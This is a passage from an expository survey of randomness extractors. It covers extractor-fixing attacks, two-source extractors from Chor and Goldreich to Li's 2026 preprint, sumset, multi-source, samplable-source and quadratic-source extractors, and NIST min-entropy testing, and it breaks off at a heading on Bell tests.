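All these guarantees require the source to be independent of the extractor seed. Once a party knows the seed, the extractor is a fixed function, and the party can choose to supply only strings that give the same first output bit, as in the proof of Chor and Goldreich's theorem. Coretti, Farshim and colleagues call this the extractor-fixing attack in *Multi-Source Randomness Extraction and Generation in the Random-Oracle Model* (2025).

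The attack can take very little computation. Suppose an institution publishes the 377-bit seed of a Toeplitz hash in January and in June asks a party for a 256-bit string. The first four bits of the hash will pick one of 16 options. The party generates strings by tossing fair coins until the hash of one picks its favourite option, which takes 16 attempts on average. The submitted string is uniform on about 2^252 possibilities, so it has about 252 bits of min-entropy, more than the required 200. By solving linear equations instead of guessing, the party could fix 56 of the 122 output bits and still have 200 bits of min-entropy.

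The attack is impossible if the party must submit its string before the institution draws the extractor seed. But then the institution needs new uniform bits for every lottery, and it could use those bits directly as the selection seed.

Researchers disagree about how far a user can trust a single public seed. Barak and colleagues consider it reasonable for biometric data or physical measurements when the attacker is too limited to make the source depend on the seed. Coretti and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that sources are independent of a public value set once and for all. The first view seems right for a noisy circuit, and the second for a string from someone with an interest in the result.

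Many systems use no extractor seed and instead apply a cryptographic hash function to the raw bits. To analyse this, Coretti and colleagues model the hash function as a random oracle, a function that anyone can query and whose values are all drawn at random. The party in the lottery can still query the oracle on one string after another until the result is favourable.

Their own result is that the method works if at least two independent sources each supply a part of the input. One party can still try as many strings as it likes, but it can't compute the result without knowing the other part. Suppose first that everyone can make only a limited number of queries. If there are ℓ sources with at most q queries each, an observer with Q queries can tell the output from uniform with advantage at most (ℓq + Q)/2^k, where 2^−k bounds the chance that someone with enough queries of their own guesses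 a source's string. For two sources with 2^40 queries each, an observer with 2^60 queries and k = 128, this is about 2^−68.

The main theorem allows each source to depend on the entire oracle and limits only the observer's queries. Its bound is a root of a ratio. For two sources of n-bit strings, each with k bits of min-entropy, the ratio is small only if 2^(2k) is much larger than Q × 2^(n+1), where Q is the number of queries. With 256-bit strings and 2^60 queries, each source needs well over 159 bits of min-entropy. Because the observer's queries are limited, the output can be longer than a statistical guarantee would permit.

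Another attack by Coretti and colleagues shows that the min-entropy must hold even against someone who knows the whole oracle. Two sources that never communicate can each search the oracle for the smallest x such that hashing the pair (x, x) gives x. Such an x exists with probability at least 63%. If one exists, both submit it, and the output is x. Someone who can make only a few queries can't guess x in advance, but anyone who sees the output can hash it with itself, get the same value back, and recognize that it isn't random.

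Coretti and colleagues leave open the case where the observer also knows the whole oracle and each source is hard to guess even with that knowledge. Their proofs also treat the hash function as a single random object, whereas real hash functions apply a smaller function repeatedly.

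## From 1985 to November 2026: Extractors for two or more independent sources

A seeded extractor needs uniform bits that are independent of the source. In work first presented in 1985, Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich replaced these bits with a second weak source. A two-source extractor is a fixed function of two strings whose output is within ε of uniform for every pair of independent sources with enough min-entropy, even if neither source is close to uniform.

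Chor and Goldreich proved that every fixed function is constant on some source of high min-entropy, but independence limits how bad a pair of sources can be. If each source is uniform on a set of strings, the pair is uniform on a rectangle, which contains every combination of a string from the first set with a string from the second. A pair of sources is therefore bad only if the function's output is biased over the whole rectangle, and a good function has no large rectangle on which its output is biased.

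### The inner product

Chor and Goldreich used the inner product of two n-bit strings,

x·y = x1y1 XOR x2y2 XOR … XOR xnyn,

which XORs the bits of x at the positions where y has a 1. If the sources are independent and have min-entropies k1 and k2, the output has a bias of at most 2^((n−k1−k2)/2).

For the proof, let P(x) and Q(y) be the probabilities of the strings x and y, and represent output 0 as +1 and output 1 as −1. The bias is then the absolute value of the average output.

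1. Let g(x) be the average output when the first string is x, which is the sum of Q(y) × (−1)^(x·y) over all y. The overall average is the sum of P(x) × g(x) over all x.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most the square root of the sum of P(x)² times the sum of g(x)².
3. The sum of P(x)² is the collision probability of the first source, which is at most 2^−k1.
4. Expanding g(x)² gives a term Q(y) × Q(y′) × (−1)^(x·(y XOR y′)) for every pair y, y′. If y and y′ differ, this term is positive for half of all strings x and negative for the other half, so it cancels in the sum over x. The terms with y = y′ remain, and they add up to 2^n times the collision probability of the second source. The sum of g(x)² is therefore at most 2^(n−k2).
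5. The bias is thus at most √(2^−k1 × 2^(n−k2)), which is the stated bound.

For two 1,000-bit strings with 600 bits of min-entropy each, the bias is at most 2^−100. With 510 bits each, the bound is 2^−10, or about 0.1%. With 500 bits each, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, and the inner product can fail completely. Suppose x has 500 fair bits followed by 500 zeros, while y has 500 zeros followed by 500 fair bits. At every position at least one string has a 0, so the inner product is always 0.

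The same problem occurs with every subspace of 2^500 strings. A subspace is a set of strings closed under XOR, and its orthogonal complement is the set of strings whose inner product with every member of the subspace is 0. A subspace of 2^500 strings has a complement of the same size, so the two sets give a pair of sources whose inner product is always 0.

A lottery over 16 options needs four output bits. An institution can get them by multiplying x and y as elements of a finite field with 2^n elements and keeping m = 4 bits of the product. The XOR of any non-empty set of the kept bits is the inner product of x with an invertible linear function of y, so it obeys the same bias bound. If every such XOR has bias at most β, then the m bits are within ½ × β × 2^(m/2) of uniform, by an XOR lemma that also uses Cauchy–Schwarz. With 600 bits of min-entropy in each 1,000-bit string, four output bits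 are within 2^−99 of uniform. The same strings would yield 122 bits within 2^−40 of uniform.

The output also looks fair to someone who has read x but not y, because the proof still works with the absolute value of g(x) in place of g(x). A two-source extractor with this property is called strong, by analogy with strong seeded extractors.

### What a random function achieves

The inner product needs far more min-entropy than the best possible function. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the output for each pair of 1,000-bit strings. For two given sets of 2^k strings, the output has a bias above β with probability at most 2e^(−β² × 4^k/2), and there are fewer than 2^(2,000 × 2^k) ways to choose the two sets. With k = 90 and β = 2^−39, the probabilities for all choices add up to less than 1. Some function therefore has an error of at most 2^−40 on every pair of independent sources with 90 bits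 of min-entropy each.

Two-source extractors exist when k is at least log n + 2 log(1/ε) + O(1), and their output can have 2k − 2 log(1/ε) − O(1) bits. But the table of a random function on two 1,000-bit strings has 2^2,000 entries, which is too many to store. The problem for the next four decades was to find an explicit extractor, one that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

### The barrier at entropy rate 1/2

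Ben-Aroya, Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain in *A New Approach for Constructing Low-Error, Two-Source Extractors* why progress below entropy rate 1/2 was hard. One way to build a two-source extractor is to use the second weak string as the seed of a strong seeded extractor. If there are D possible seeds, the limits on seed length keep the average error at about 1/√D or higher. An average of 1/√D guarantees only that at most D^(1/2+β) seeds have an error above D^−β. A weak seed with an entropy rate well above 1/2 + β will rarely be one of these. At a rate below 1/2, the seed could be uniform over the bad ones, so a proof needs some property that seeded extractors in general do not have.

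In 2005 Ran Raz built a two-source extractor in which only one source needs an entropy rate above 1/2. The other needs min-entropy of only order log n. This extractor can replace a seeded extractor when the seed is defective, for example when it has only 60% of full min-entropy. Raz's original construction takes polynomial time of degree at least 4, or on the order of 10^24 steps for a million-bit string. *An efficient construction of Raz's two-source randomness extractor* (2025) reduces this to quasi-linear time, which is roughly proportional to the input length.

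Jean Bourgain got both sources slightly below rate 1/2 in the same year. The inner product fails on subspaces, but encoding the strings first can avoid them. One can, for example, replace a field element x with the pair (x, x²). In a field where 1 + 1 is not 0, these pairs form a parabola, and no straight line contains more than two of them. Bourgain's analysis uses the sum-product phenomenon: unless a set of field elements is close to a subfield, adding its members or multiplying them produces many new elements. Mark Lewko revisited this approach in 2019 and lowered the rate to just above 4/9. Both extractors have an error of 2^(−cn) for some positive constant c.

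### Non-malleable extractors

The next advance relied on an object from cryptography. In privacy amplification, two people share a weak secret string x, and one publicly sends the other an extractor seed y. This is safe if the attacker only listens, but an active attacker can replace y with a different seed, so the two people compute different keys. The attacker may then learn one key from how its owner uses it, and with an ordinary extractor, that key may reveal the other.

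For example, let the key be the single bit x·y, and let the attacker flip the first bit of y. The two keys then differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. If that bit is always 0, the keys are always equal, even though x can have n − 1 bits of min-entropy.

Yevgeniy Dodis and Daniel Wichs introduced non-malleable extractors in 2009 to prevent this. Let f be any function that changes every seed to a different one. The extractor's output on a seed y must be within ε of uniform even for someone who knows both y and the output on f(y). A t-non-malleable extractor gives this guarantee against someone who knows its outputs on t other seeds, each chosen by such a function.

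The first explicit non-malleable extractors also needed an entropy rate above 1/2, according to Chattopadhyay. Later ones work with a power of log n bits of min-entropy. They first use the source and the seed to compute a short tag, which almost always differs between the real seed and the altered one. A second component then uses the tags to make the two outputs independent.

### The Chattopadhyay–Zuckerman construction

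Eshan Chattopadhyay and David Zuckerman combined these extractors with the functions that resist coalitions of dishonest parties. Their two-source extractor of 2015 needs only (log n)^C bits of min-entropy in each source, for some constant C. It works as follows:

1. Apply a t-non-malleable extractor with one output bit to the string x from the first source, once for every possible seed. This produces a table with one bit for each seed.
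2. Use the string y from the second source to select D rows of this table. To do so, apply a seeded extractor to y with each of its D possible seeds, and read every output as a row number.
3. Feed the D selected bits into a resilient function and output the result.

Almost every row of the table is good, meaning that its bit is nearly fair even given the bits in t other rows. Any t good rows therefore behave almost like t independent coin tosses. An ordinary extractor would not achieve this. With the inner product, for example, the rows for seeds s and s′ always determine the row for s XOR s′. The few bad rows may depend on the good ones in any way, just as dishonest parties may choose their bits after seeing the honest parties' bits.

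The second source keeps the total error small by selecting only D rows of the table. Each set of t good rows is only close to independent, and these errors add up across sets. If the non-malleable extractor has error ε1, the D selected rows are within about t × D^t × √ε1 of a table in which every t good rows are exactly independent. This bound is useless for the full table, which has at least on the order of 1/ε1² rows. For a small sample, the designer can choose D and t first and then make ε1 small enough.

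The sample must not contain too many bad rows. Which rows are bad depends on the distribution of the first source, and the second source is independent of the first. The counting argument that allowed a randomized algorithm to run on a weak source also applies here. Only a few strings y select too many bad rows, and a source with enough min-entropy rarely produces one of them.

The resilient function must work even when its good inputs are only t-wise independent, meaning that any t of them are independent. Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman used an explicit version of the Ajtai–Linial function, which a circuit with a few layers of AND and OR gates can compute. Mark Braverman had proved that such circuits cannot distinguish t-wise independent bits from fully independent ones when t is a large enough power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman's work appeared in the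 *Annals of Mathematics* in 2019 and won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2025, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The 30-Year Randomness Problem That Could Help Secure the Quantum Future*.

### Why the error is too large for cryptography

The resilient function also limits how small the error can be. By the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial, at least one of the D selected bits has an influence of order (log D)/D on the result. If its row is bad, the output can have a bias of that order. An error of ε therefore requires at least about 1/ε rows, and the algorithm must compute them all. An error of 2^−40 requires about a trillion rows, and an error of 2^−128 requires more than 10^38, too many for any computer to compute.

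In polynomial time, the construction can only achieve an error of n^−c, which is one in a million for n = 1,000 and c = 2. That is small enough for a lottery over 16 options but too large for a cryptographic key. A forger who succeeds with probability 2^−80 against a uniform key might succeed once in a million attempts against this one, and a computer can make a million attempts quickly. Cryptographers therefore want a negligible error, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The original extractor also outputs only one bit, while the lottery needs four. Later work by Xin Li raised the output length to a constant share of the min-entropy.

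Ben-Aroya and colleagues proposed dropping the resilient function. If the second source selects t rows and at least one of them is good, the XOR of all t bits is nearly fair, because the good bit is nearly fair even given the others. The error is then as small as that of the non-malleable extractor. But t must be large enough for the sample to include a good row, and the seed can be at most a small constant times t × log(1/ε) bits long. The best explicit constructions at the time needed seeds that grew in proportion to t². Non-malleable extractors with short enough seeds exist, but nobody knew how to construct one.

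A third independent source removes the difficulty. In 2015 Li built a three-source extractor with negligible error for sources whose min-entropy is at least a fixed power of log n. Institutions with three independent sources therefore had a low-error method, at least in theory, long before those with only two sources of low entropy rate.

### Logarithmic min-entropy in 2023

Other researchers gradually reduced the min-entropy that the 2015 construction required. Li (2023) reduced it to order log n, which is optimal up to a constant factor, in *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More*. Li's extractor outputs one bit with constant error.

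The result also matters in combinatorics because an extractor with any error below the trivial one is not constant on any large rectangle, so it yields a graph in which no large set of vertices has every pair joined by an edge or no pair joined. In 1947 Paul Erdős used a random graph to prove that some graph on N vertices has no such set larger than order log N. Li gives an explicit graph with no such set larger than a power of log N.

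In comments on Li's paper, Oded Goldreich considers the error a crucial parameter. He thinks it is far more important to reach any desired error ε with min-entropy that is a power of log(n/ε) than to reduce the constant factor in front of log n. He is clearly right for someone who wants to generate a key, because a constant error is then unacceptable however little min-entropy the extractor needs.

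### Exponentially small error at any constant rate

In a November 2026 preprint, *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate*, Li gives explicit two-source extractors with an error of 2^(−cn) for every constant entropy rate δ above 0. The lowest previous rate with an error this small was Lewko's 4/9. The output has 2k − O(log(1/ε) + 1) bits, so when the error ε is large, it contains almost all the min-entropy of both sources.

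The proof relies on the rank of a one-bit function of x and y, which is the smallest r for which the function is an inner product of an r-bit encoding of x and an r-bit encoding of y. The inner product of x and y itself has rank n, while a random function has an enormous rank. Eli Ben-Sasson and Noga Ron-Zewi had used a tool called approximate duality to show that if a function with rank of order n has a bias above 2^(−cn) on some large rectangle, it is constant on a somewhat smaller one. So a function with rank of order n that is not constant on any large rectangle must have an exponentially small bias on all slightly larger ones.

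This reduces the task to finding a function of low rank that takes both values on every large rectangle. Li's construction has three main steps:

1. Apply a condenser to x and to y with every one of its seeds. The number of seeds is a constant that depends on δ, and it is a power of two, 2D. Discard one seed. Each of the other 2D − 1 gives a row with two strings, u from x and v from y.
2. In each row, read u and v as elements of a finite field and compute uv + (uv)³ + (uv)^5 and so on. The first row uses one term, the second two, the third four, and the number doubles with each row. Shorten each result to an element w of a smaller field.
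3. Add up all products of D different values w, and output some bits of the sum.

Within suitable smaller rectangles, at least D rows are good, meaning that u and v both have almost full min-entropy. Li's construction doesn't identify the good rows, so step 3 must work for any D rows.

The doubling prevents good rows from cancelling each other. If each string in a row has M bits, a row with J terms has rank at most JM, and a good row's rank stays close to JM on large rectangles. All earlier rows together have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + J/2 = J − 1 terms, so their combined rank is at most (J−1)M, which is too small to cancel the new row. Using approximate duality, Li concludes that the values w of the good rows are jointly almost uniform. In particular, for any field element α, they can all equal α at the same time.

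The sum in step 3 then acts like a majority vote. With D = 2 there are three values, and the sum is w1w2 + w1w3 + w2w3. If two of them equal α and the third is z, the sum is α² + αz + αz, which equals α² for any z because adding an element to itself gives 0 in these fields. More generally, when D is a power of two and D of the values equal α, the sum is α^D. Every field element is α^D for some α, so the output can take every value and no XOR of its bits is constant. The rank is still of order n, and a second use of approximate duality makes the error exponentially small.

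To extend the output, Li uses a short first output S as the seed for two seeded extractors, one applied to x and one to y. The final output consists of S and both results. A seeded extractor normally needs a seed that is independent of its input, but S depends on both strings. Li proves that this dependence can be controlled by computing S with a non-malleable two-source extractor, whose output is close to uniform even given its output on altered strings, provided that each string is altered separately.

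The theorem holds only for strings longer than some n_δ and errors above 2^(−b_δ × n), with neither constant specified. The construction suggests that n_δ is large and b_δ is small. With 64 condenser seeds, the last row's sum has 2^62 terms. A computer can evaluate it quickly as a geometric series, but the rank grows with the number of terms, and a higher rank weakens the error bound. Because the constants are unspecified, an institution with two 1,000-bit strings can't tell whether the theorem applies to them, but it can calculate the bound for the inner product exactly.

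### The result of Doron and Goodman

Dean Doron and Jesse Goodman independently built two-source extractors for min-entropy n^(1−α) with an error of 2^(−k^α), for some constant α > 0. Their extractors work at much lower min-entropy than Li's, but at any constant rate Li's have a smaller error and a longer output. No values are stated for α or for Li's constants. According to the acknowledgments in Li's preprint, Doron and Goodman had preliminary results at the end of December 2025. Li found a separate extractor for min-entropy of order n/log n around August 2026, learned of their work in September and then developed the constant-rate construction by different methods. Doron and Goodman have not published their result, which Li's reference list gives as a manuscript in preparation titled "Low-error extractors".

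Li's proof is public, but other researchers have had little time to check it. Li says that ChatGPT Astra contributed important technical ideas to the proofs and helped draft the manuscript, but that most of the high-level ideas are the author's own.

The table gives the requirements for two n-bit sources. The letters c, C, α and θ stand for positive constants that may differ between rows.

| Two-source extractor | Min-entropy k of each source | Error | Output bits |
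|---|---|---|---|
| Chor and Goldreich, 1985, with later improvements in output | above n/2 | 2^(−cn) | order n |
| Bourgain, 2005 | slightly below n/2 | 2^(−cn) | order n |
| Raz, 2005 | above n/2 in one, order log n in the other | exponentially small in the smaller min-entropy | order of the smaller min-entropy |
| Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman, 2015 | (log n)^C | n^(−c) | 1 |
| Lewko, 2019 | just above 4n/9 | 2^(−cn) | at least 1 |
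| Li, 2023 | order log n | constant | 1 |
| Li's preprint, 2026 | δn, for any constant δ | 2^(−cn) or larger | 2k − O(log(1/ε) + 1) |
| Li's preprint, 2026, strong version | Cn/log n | 2^(−n^(1/2−θ)) or larger | k − O(log(1/ε) + 1) |
| Doron and Goodman, unpublished | n^(1−α) | 2^(−k^α) | fewer than Li's at constant rates |
| Random function | log n + 2 log(1/ε) + O(1) | any | 2k − 2 log(1/ε) − O(1) |

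### When only the XOR of two strings is available

Sometimes the user gets only the XOR of the two strings, for example because a device mixes two noise signals before recording them. Chattopadhyay and Li introduced extractors for this case, called sumset extractors. These extractors also work for several other kinds of source, including bit-fixing sources, because a bit-fixing source can be written as the XOR of two independent sources, each with half of the good bits.

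The inner product can't be used here because it needs x and y separately. In the 2026 preprint, Li replaces the products in step 2 with a power of the sum, (u + v)^d, where d is one less than a power of two. In these fields, (u + v)³ equals u³ + u²v + uv² + v³, so the power still contains products of u and v. Li also uses a linear condenser, because a nonlinear one would not preserve the sum. The extractor outputs at least k − 2 log(1/ε) − 10 bits at any constant rate, again only for sufficiently long strings. This is about half the output of the two-source version.

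### Three good sources among many

An institution may have many sources without knowing which are good. Suppose again that ten institutions each submit a string for the lottery. XOR is guaranteed to work only if one of the strings is uniform. If the first bit of every string is stuck, the first bit of the XOR is stuck too, however many institutions submit strings.

Some of the N independent sources may have no min-entropy, and the user can't tell which, so an extractor must work whenever enough of them are good. In 2020 Chattopadhyay, Goodman and colleagues gave explicit low-error extractors that need about N^(1/2) good sources, each with min-entropy at least a power of log n. In 2021 Chattopadhyay and Goodman reduced the number of good sources to N^0.01 for large N, and in 2025 they reduced it to three for any N.

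The key ingredient is a leakage-resilient extractor for three sources. Its output stays close to uniform even for someone who learns a limited number of bits, each computed from at most two of the three strings. Suppose we apply such an extractor to every group of three strings and XOR the results. Ten institutions form 120 groups, and one of these consists of three good sources.

Once the strings of all the other sources are fixed, the result of every other group depends on at most two of the three good sources, because each of those groups lacks at least one. The extractor's output on the good group is therefore close to uniform even given the results of the other 119 groups, and so is the XOR of all 120. An ordinary three-source extractor would not be enough, because its result on the good group could be closely related to its results on groups that share two of the same strings.

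This argument works only if the bad sources are independent of the good ones, so that fixing the bad strings leaves the distribution of the good strings unchanged. If a bad string can depend on a good one, a group that lacks this good source may still contain information about it, and the argument fails. An institution that submits last and has seen the other nine strings can try strings until its favourite option wins, just like a party who knows the extractor seed. Three good sources protect against any number of broken devices or dishonest institutions that submit without seeing the good strings, but not against a dishonest institution that sees them first.

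### What breaks independence

Independence is a property of the two sources together, so no test of either source alone can confirm it. Suppose one party tosses 1,000 fair coins to produce x. A second party sees x and tosses 1,000 fair coins to produce y, starting again whenever the inner product x·y is 1, which takes two attempts on average. Each string on its own is almost uniform, and together they have 1,999 of a possible 2,000 bits of min-entropy, but their inner product is always 0. The same attack works against every two-source extractor, because the second party can evaluate any explicit function.

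Dependence can also arise by accident. Two servers might draw their bits from the same generator, or two chips might pick up the same electrical interference. In the extreme case, y is a copy of x, and x·y is the XOR of all the bits of x, which is constant if x always has an even number of ones.

A limited leak does less damage. Suppose the second party sees only a 50-bit summary of x before choosing y. Given the summary, x and y are independent, and the average min-entropy of x has fallen by at most 50 bits. If x had 600 bits before the leak and y still has 600 bits given the summary, the bias of the inner product is at most 2^((1,000−550−600)/2), or 2^−75. The institution can allow for a leak by requiring more min-entropy if it can limit the leak's size.

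Limiting the correlation between the finished strings is not enough, because even one bit of dependence between them can determine the output completely. In the attack with two attempts, x and y share only about one bit of Shannon information, but the second party had to know all of x to create that correlation. A 50-bit leak before the second party chooses y can be harmless.

Chattopadhyay surveys several models that relax independence. In some, faulty sources may depend on a few of the good ones. Others bound the correlation between two sources or allow joint leakage from a limited number of sources. Each model replaces independence with a weaker assumption about who could see what. An institution has to justify that assumption from the way it collects the strings.

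## From 2000: Single sources whose generator is limited or can be tested

An institution with one source and no extractor seed needs an assumption other than independence. It can assume that whoever generates the bits has limited computing power, or it can feed the bits into a quantum device and test how the device responds.

### A generator that can run the extractor

Every fixed function is constant on some source of high min-entropy, but that source may be very hard to produce. Trevisan and Vadhan (2000), in *Extracting Randomness from Samplable Distributions*, therefore considered only samplable sources, which a circuit of limited size can generate from fair coin tosses. A circuit's size is its number of gates, roughly the number of elementary steps in the computation. The bits of a samplable source may depend on each other in any way. Trevisan and Vadhan argue that samplable sources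 are a reasonable model of the sources found in nature.

The limit on size achieves nothing if the generator can still run the extractor. Suppose a function outputs 1 on half of all n-bit strings and 0 on the rest. A generator can bias it as follows:

1. Draw a uniform string x.
2. If the function outputs 1 on x, submit x.
3. Otherwise, draw a new uniform string and submit it, whatever the function outputs.

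The function outputs 1 on the submitted string with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. No string has probability above 1.5 × 2^−n, so the source's min-entropy is within 0.6 bits of the maximum, n. A generator that draws up to ten strings gets a 1 with probability 99.9%, and its source's min-entropy is still within one bit of n.

The three-step generator evaluates the function only once. Trevisan and Vadhan conclude that an extractor must use more computation than the generators it is meant to handle.

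### Why a larger extractor can work

If the extractor may use more computation than the generator, a counting argument shows that good extractors exist. Fifty bits per gate are enough to describe a circuit with a million gates, so such circuits can generate at most about 2^50,000,000 different sources of 1,000-bit strings. If a fair coin toss decides a function's output on each string, then on any one of these sources with 40 bits of min-entropy, the output has a bias above 1% with probability below 2^−79,000,000. Almost every function therefore has a bias of at most 1% on all such sources.

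The table of such a function has 2^1,000 entries. Trevisan and Vadhan showed that a function from a much smaller family also works, and that it can be computed by a circuit only polynomially larger than the generator. If the generator has s gates, the function can output k − 2 log(1/ε) − O(log s) bits.

The party may know the function and spend years designing its generator, because the count covers every circuit of the given size. But a million gates is a very low limit for a person with a laptop, which performs billions of operations per second. The assumption is easier to defend for a noisy circuit than for a participant with a stake in the result.

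The counting argument doesn't provide a specific function. If an explicit extractor ran in time t and handled all generators of size s, computing it would be a problem that an algorithm can solve in time t but no circuit much smaller than s can solve. If a much smaller circuit could compute the extractor, a generator could include that circuit and redraw strings as above. Nobody can currently prove that suitable problems of this kind exist, so explicit constructions have to assume that they do.

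### Turning a hard problem into an extractor

Trevisan and Vadhan's basic idea is that a function is a good extractor if it is hard to predict, even for a nondeterministic circuit. Such a circuit can guess extra bits, and it accepts an input if any guess makes it accept.

Suppose a small generator produces a source that is uniform on 1/1,024 of all strings, and a function f outputs 1 on 60% of those strings. A nondeterministic circuit can then predict f on a uniform string x. It guesses the generator's coin tosses to check whether the generator can produce x. It predicts 1 if the generator can and tosses a coin otherwise, so it is right with probability 1/2 + 0.1/1,024, or about 50.01%. If no nondeterministic circuit of this size can predict f that well, no such source exists.

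A function that no efficient circuit can compute may still fail to extract randomness from a source that an efficient circuit generates. Let π be a permutation of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Let f(x) be a bit of information about the string y with π(y) = x, chosen so that no efficient circuit can predict it from x noticeably better than by guessing. A generator can pick a random y for which this bit is 0 and output π(y), without ever inverting π. The output has about n − 1 bits of min-entropy, but f is always 0 on it.

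### Lower min-entropy and weaker assumptions

The first explicit extractor needed a min-entropy of (1−η)n, for some small constant η. It also relied on the strong assumption that some problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) require circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits have special gates for the sixth level of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large classes of problems, starting with NP.

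Between 2023 and 2025, Marshall Ball, Ronen Shaltiel and others replaced the special gates with ordinary nondeterminism for sources of nearly full min-entropy. Separately, they reduced the required min-entropy to n^(1/i) for any whole number i, with gates for level i + 3.

Oh and Shaltiel's *Extractors for Samplable Distributions from the Two-Source Extractor Recipe*, presented at STOC in June 2026, gives an extractor for min-entropy of order log n. It adapts the Chattopadhyay–Zuckerman construction, in which the first source determines a table with a few bad rows and the second source selects rows from it. If a small circuit generates the first source, an efficient procedure can recognize the bad rows. Oh and Shaltiel therefore replace the second source with a pseudorandom generator based on a hard function. If this generator selected too many bad rows, the procedure could distinguish its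 output from uniform bits, which would contradict the hardness of the function.

Their assumption involves only deterministic computation. It is roughly that some problems with exponential-time algorithms remain hard for faster exponential-time algorithms that also get a limited amount of stored advice. Nobody knows whether this assumption follows from the earlier ones or implies them. The extractor outputs only one bit and has constant error, which Oh and Shaltiel call significant drawbacks.

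*Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (Ball, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, November 2026) gave three further constructions. The designer can choose the constants γ, α and c in the table, with γ and α above 0.

| Extractor | The hard problem must defeat | Min-entropy k | Output bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trevisan and Vadhan | circuits with level-six gates | (1−η)n | (1−γ)k | n^−c |
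| Oh and Shaltiel | deterministic algorithms with advice | order log n | 1 | constant |
| Ball and colleagues | nondeterministic circuits | order log n | 1 | constant |
| Ball and colleagues | nondeterministic circuits | n^α | (1−γ)k | n^−c |
| Ball and colleagues | circuits with level-two gates | a power of log n | (1−γ)k | n^−c |

Four of the five researchers had claimed a stronger result in May 2026, in *Near Optimal Extractors for Samplable Sources under Nondeterministic Hardness*, combining the min-entropy of the last row with the weaker assumption of the row above. They retracted that paper in June because a lemma's proof had a mistake. The November paper achieves this combination only with an extractor that takes superpolynomial time, 2^(log² n).

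An error of n^−c is too large for cryptographic keys, and Ball and colleagues cite a result that current techniques can't make it much smaller. They also construct a multiplicative extractor, which gives no event more than e^ε times its fair probability. Its output therefore has a deficiency of at most 1.44ε bits, so the 2^d rule applies. With ε = 0.1, a forger who succeeds with probability 2^−80 against a uniform key succeeds with probability at most 1.11 × 2^−80 against the extracted one, and no option in a 16-option lottery wins with probability above 6.9%. Like the 2^d rule, the guarantee doesn't cover the one-time pad.

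### Quadratic sources

If the generator is simple enough, extraction requires no unproven assumption. A quadratic source starts from hidden fair bits, and each of its n output bits is an XOR of some hidden bits and some products of two hidden bits. In *Quadratic Extractors* (2026), Chandrasekaran, Goodman and Zuckerman gave an explicit extractor for quadratic sources with min-entropy at least (log n)^C, for some constant C. The output length is a power of the min-entropy, and the error is a negative power of n. The best previous extractor needed roughly n − √(log n) bits of min-entropy. Ignoring constants, this is all but four or five bits for a million-bit string.

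The difficulty was that sumset extractors, the most powerful general tool for single sources, cannot handle all quadratic sources. A sumset extractor works on the XOR of two independent sources. One example it cannot handle is the source that outputs the pair (x, x³), where x is a random element of a finite field with 2^r elements. This source is quadratic because squaring is linear in such a field, so each bit of x³ = x × x² is a sum of products of two bits of x.

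Different pairs of strings from this source have different XORs. If x XOR y = a and x³ XOR y³ = b, then xy = (a³ + b)/a, and the sum and product of x and y determine the pair. If four different strings a1 + b1, a1 + b2, a2 + b1 and a2 + b2 were all in the source, the XOR of a1 + b1 and a2 + b2 would equal the XOR of a1 + b2 and a2 + b1, which is impossible. The source therefore contains no four different strings of this form, but the XOR of two independent sources with more than one bit of min-entropy each always contains four such strings.

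Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from a simple extractor that uses the first d bits of the string as the seed for extracting from the whole string. They show that one can split the hidden bits into two independent parts so that the seed depends on only one part, while the other retains enough randomness. For sources where this simple extractor fails, they exploit the structure that causes the failure. The final construction also needs what they call a rank combiner. ChatGPT Astra supplied an explicit one after they defined it.

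The theorem also covers sources in which each bit depends on only two hidden bits. Earlier extractors for these sources needed about n^(1/2) bits of min-entropy. For sources generated by polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, the requirement falls from about n^(1/2) to about n^(1/3). Since the theorem gives no value for C, it is unclear whether it applies to strings of practical length. If C were 5, a million-bit string would need about three million bits of min-entropy, which is more than it can contain.

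### Why tests of the output can't certify min-entropy

An institution cannot avoid making assumptions about a generator by testing only its output bits. Suppose a test accepts fair bits with probability 99%. Then at least one string must pass with probability 99% or more, even if the test itself makes random choices. A device that always outputs this string has zero min-entropy but passes at least as often as a fair one. Running the device many times does not help, because the combined outputs are one longer string.

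The device's output can look random even if its maker knows it in advance. The maker could toss fair coins once, store the results and sell the device as a random number generator. To a buyer who doesn't know the stored string, the output is distributed exactly like fair bits. Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, make the same point with a book of high-quality random numbers. The numbers may show no pattern, but anyone with the book can break a cipher that uses them as keys.

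Tests can still measure how predictable an honest but imperfect device is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a procedure for this in its 2018 standard, SP 800-90B. A tester collects a million consecutive samples, plus a thousand samples after each of a thousand restarts. Unless there is good evidence that the samples are independent and identically distributed, the tester computes ten estimates of the min-entropy and uses the lowest.

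The simplest estimate counts the most common value and allows for sampling error. If 60% of a million bits are 1, it gives 0.734 bits of min-entropy per bit, slightly below the true value of 0.737 for independent bits. Strictly alternating bits would score highly on this estimate, but other estimators test whether earlier samples predict the next one and would detect the pattern. The developer must also submit an estimate based on how the device produces its noise, and the final rating cannot exceed it. While the device is in use, simple health tests check whether it gets stuck or strongly favours one value.

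This procedure can reveal many defects, and gives a useful estimate if the physical account of the noise is right and the device keeps behaving as it did in the laboratory. But it doesn't prove a lower bound on min-entropy. Suppose a device encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher and a 128-bit key. The ten estimators will give its output about as high a score as fair bits, although a million bits of it have at most 128 bits of min-entropy, and no min-entropy for a maker who knows the key.

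Devices built in good faith can also fail later. ScienceAlert reports in *Physicists Just Achieved 'Perfect Randomness' For The First Time Ever* that in 2025 a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors made a hardware instruction for random numbers return predictable values while indicating success.

### Bell tests

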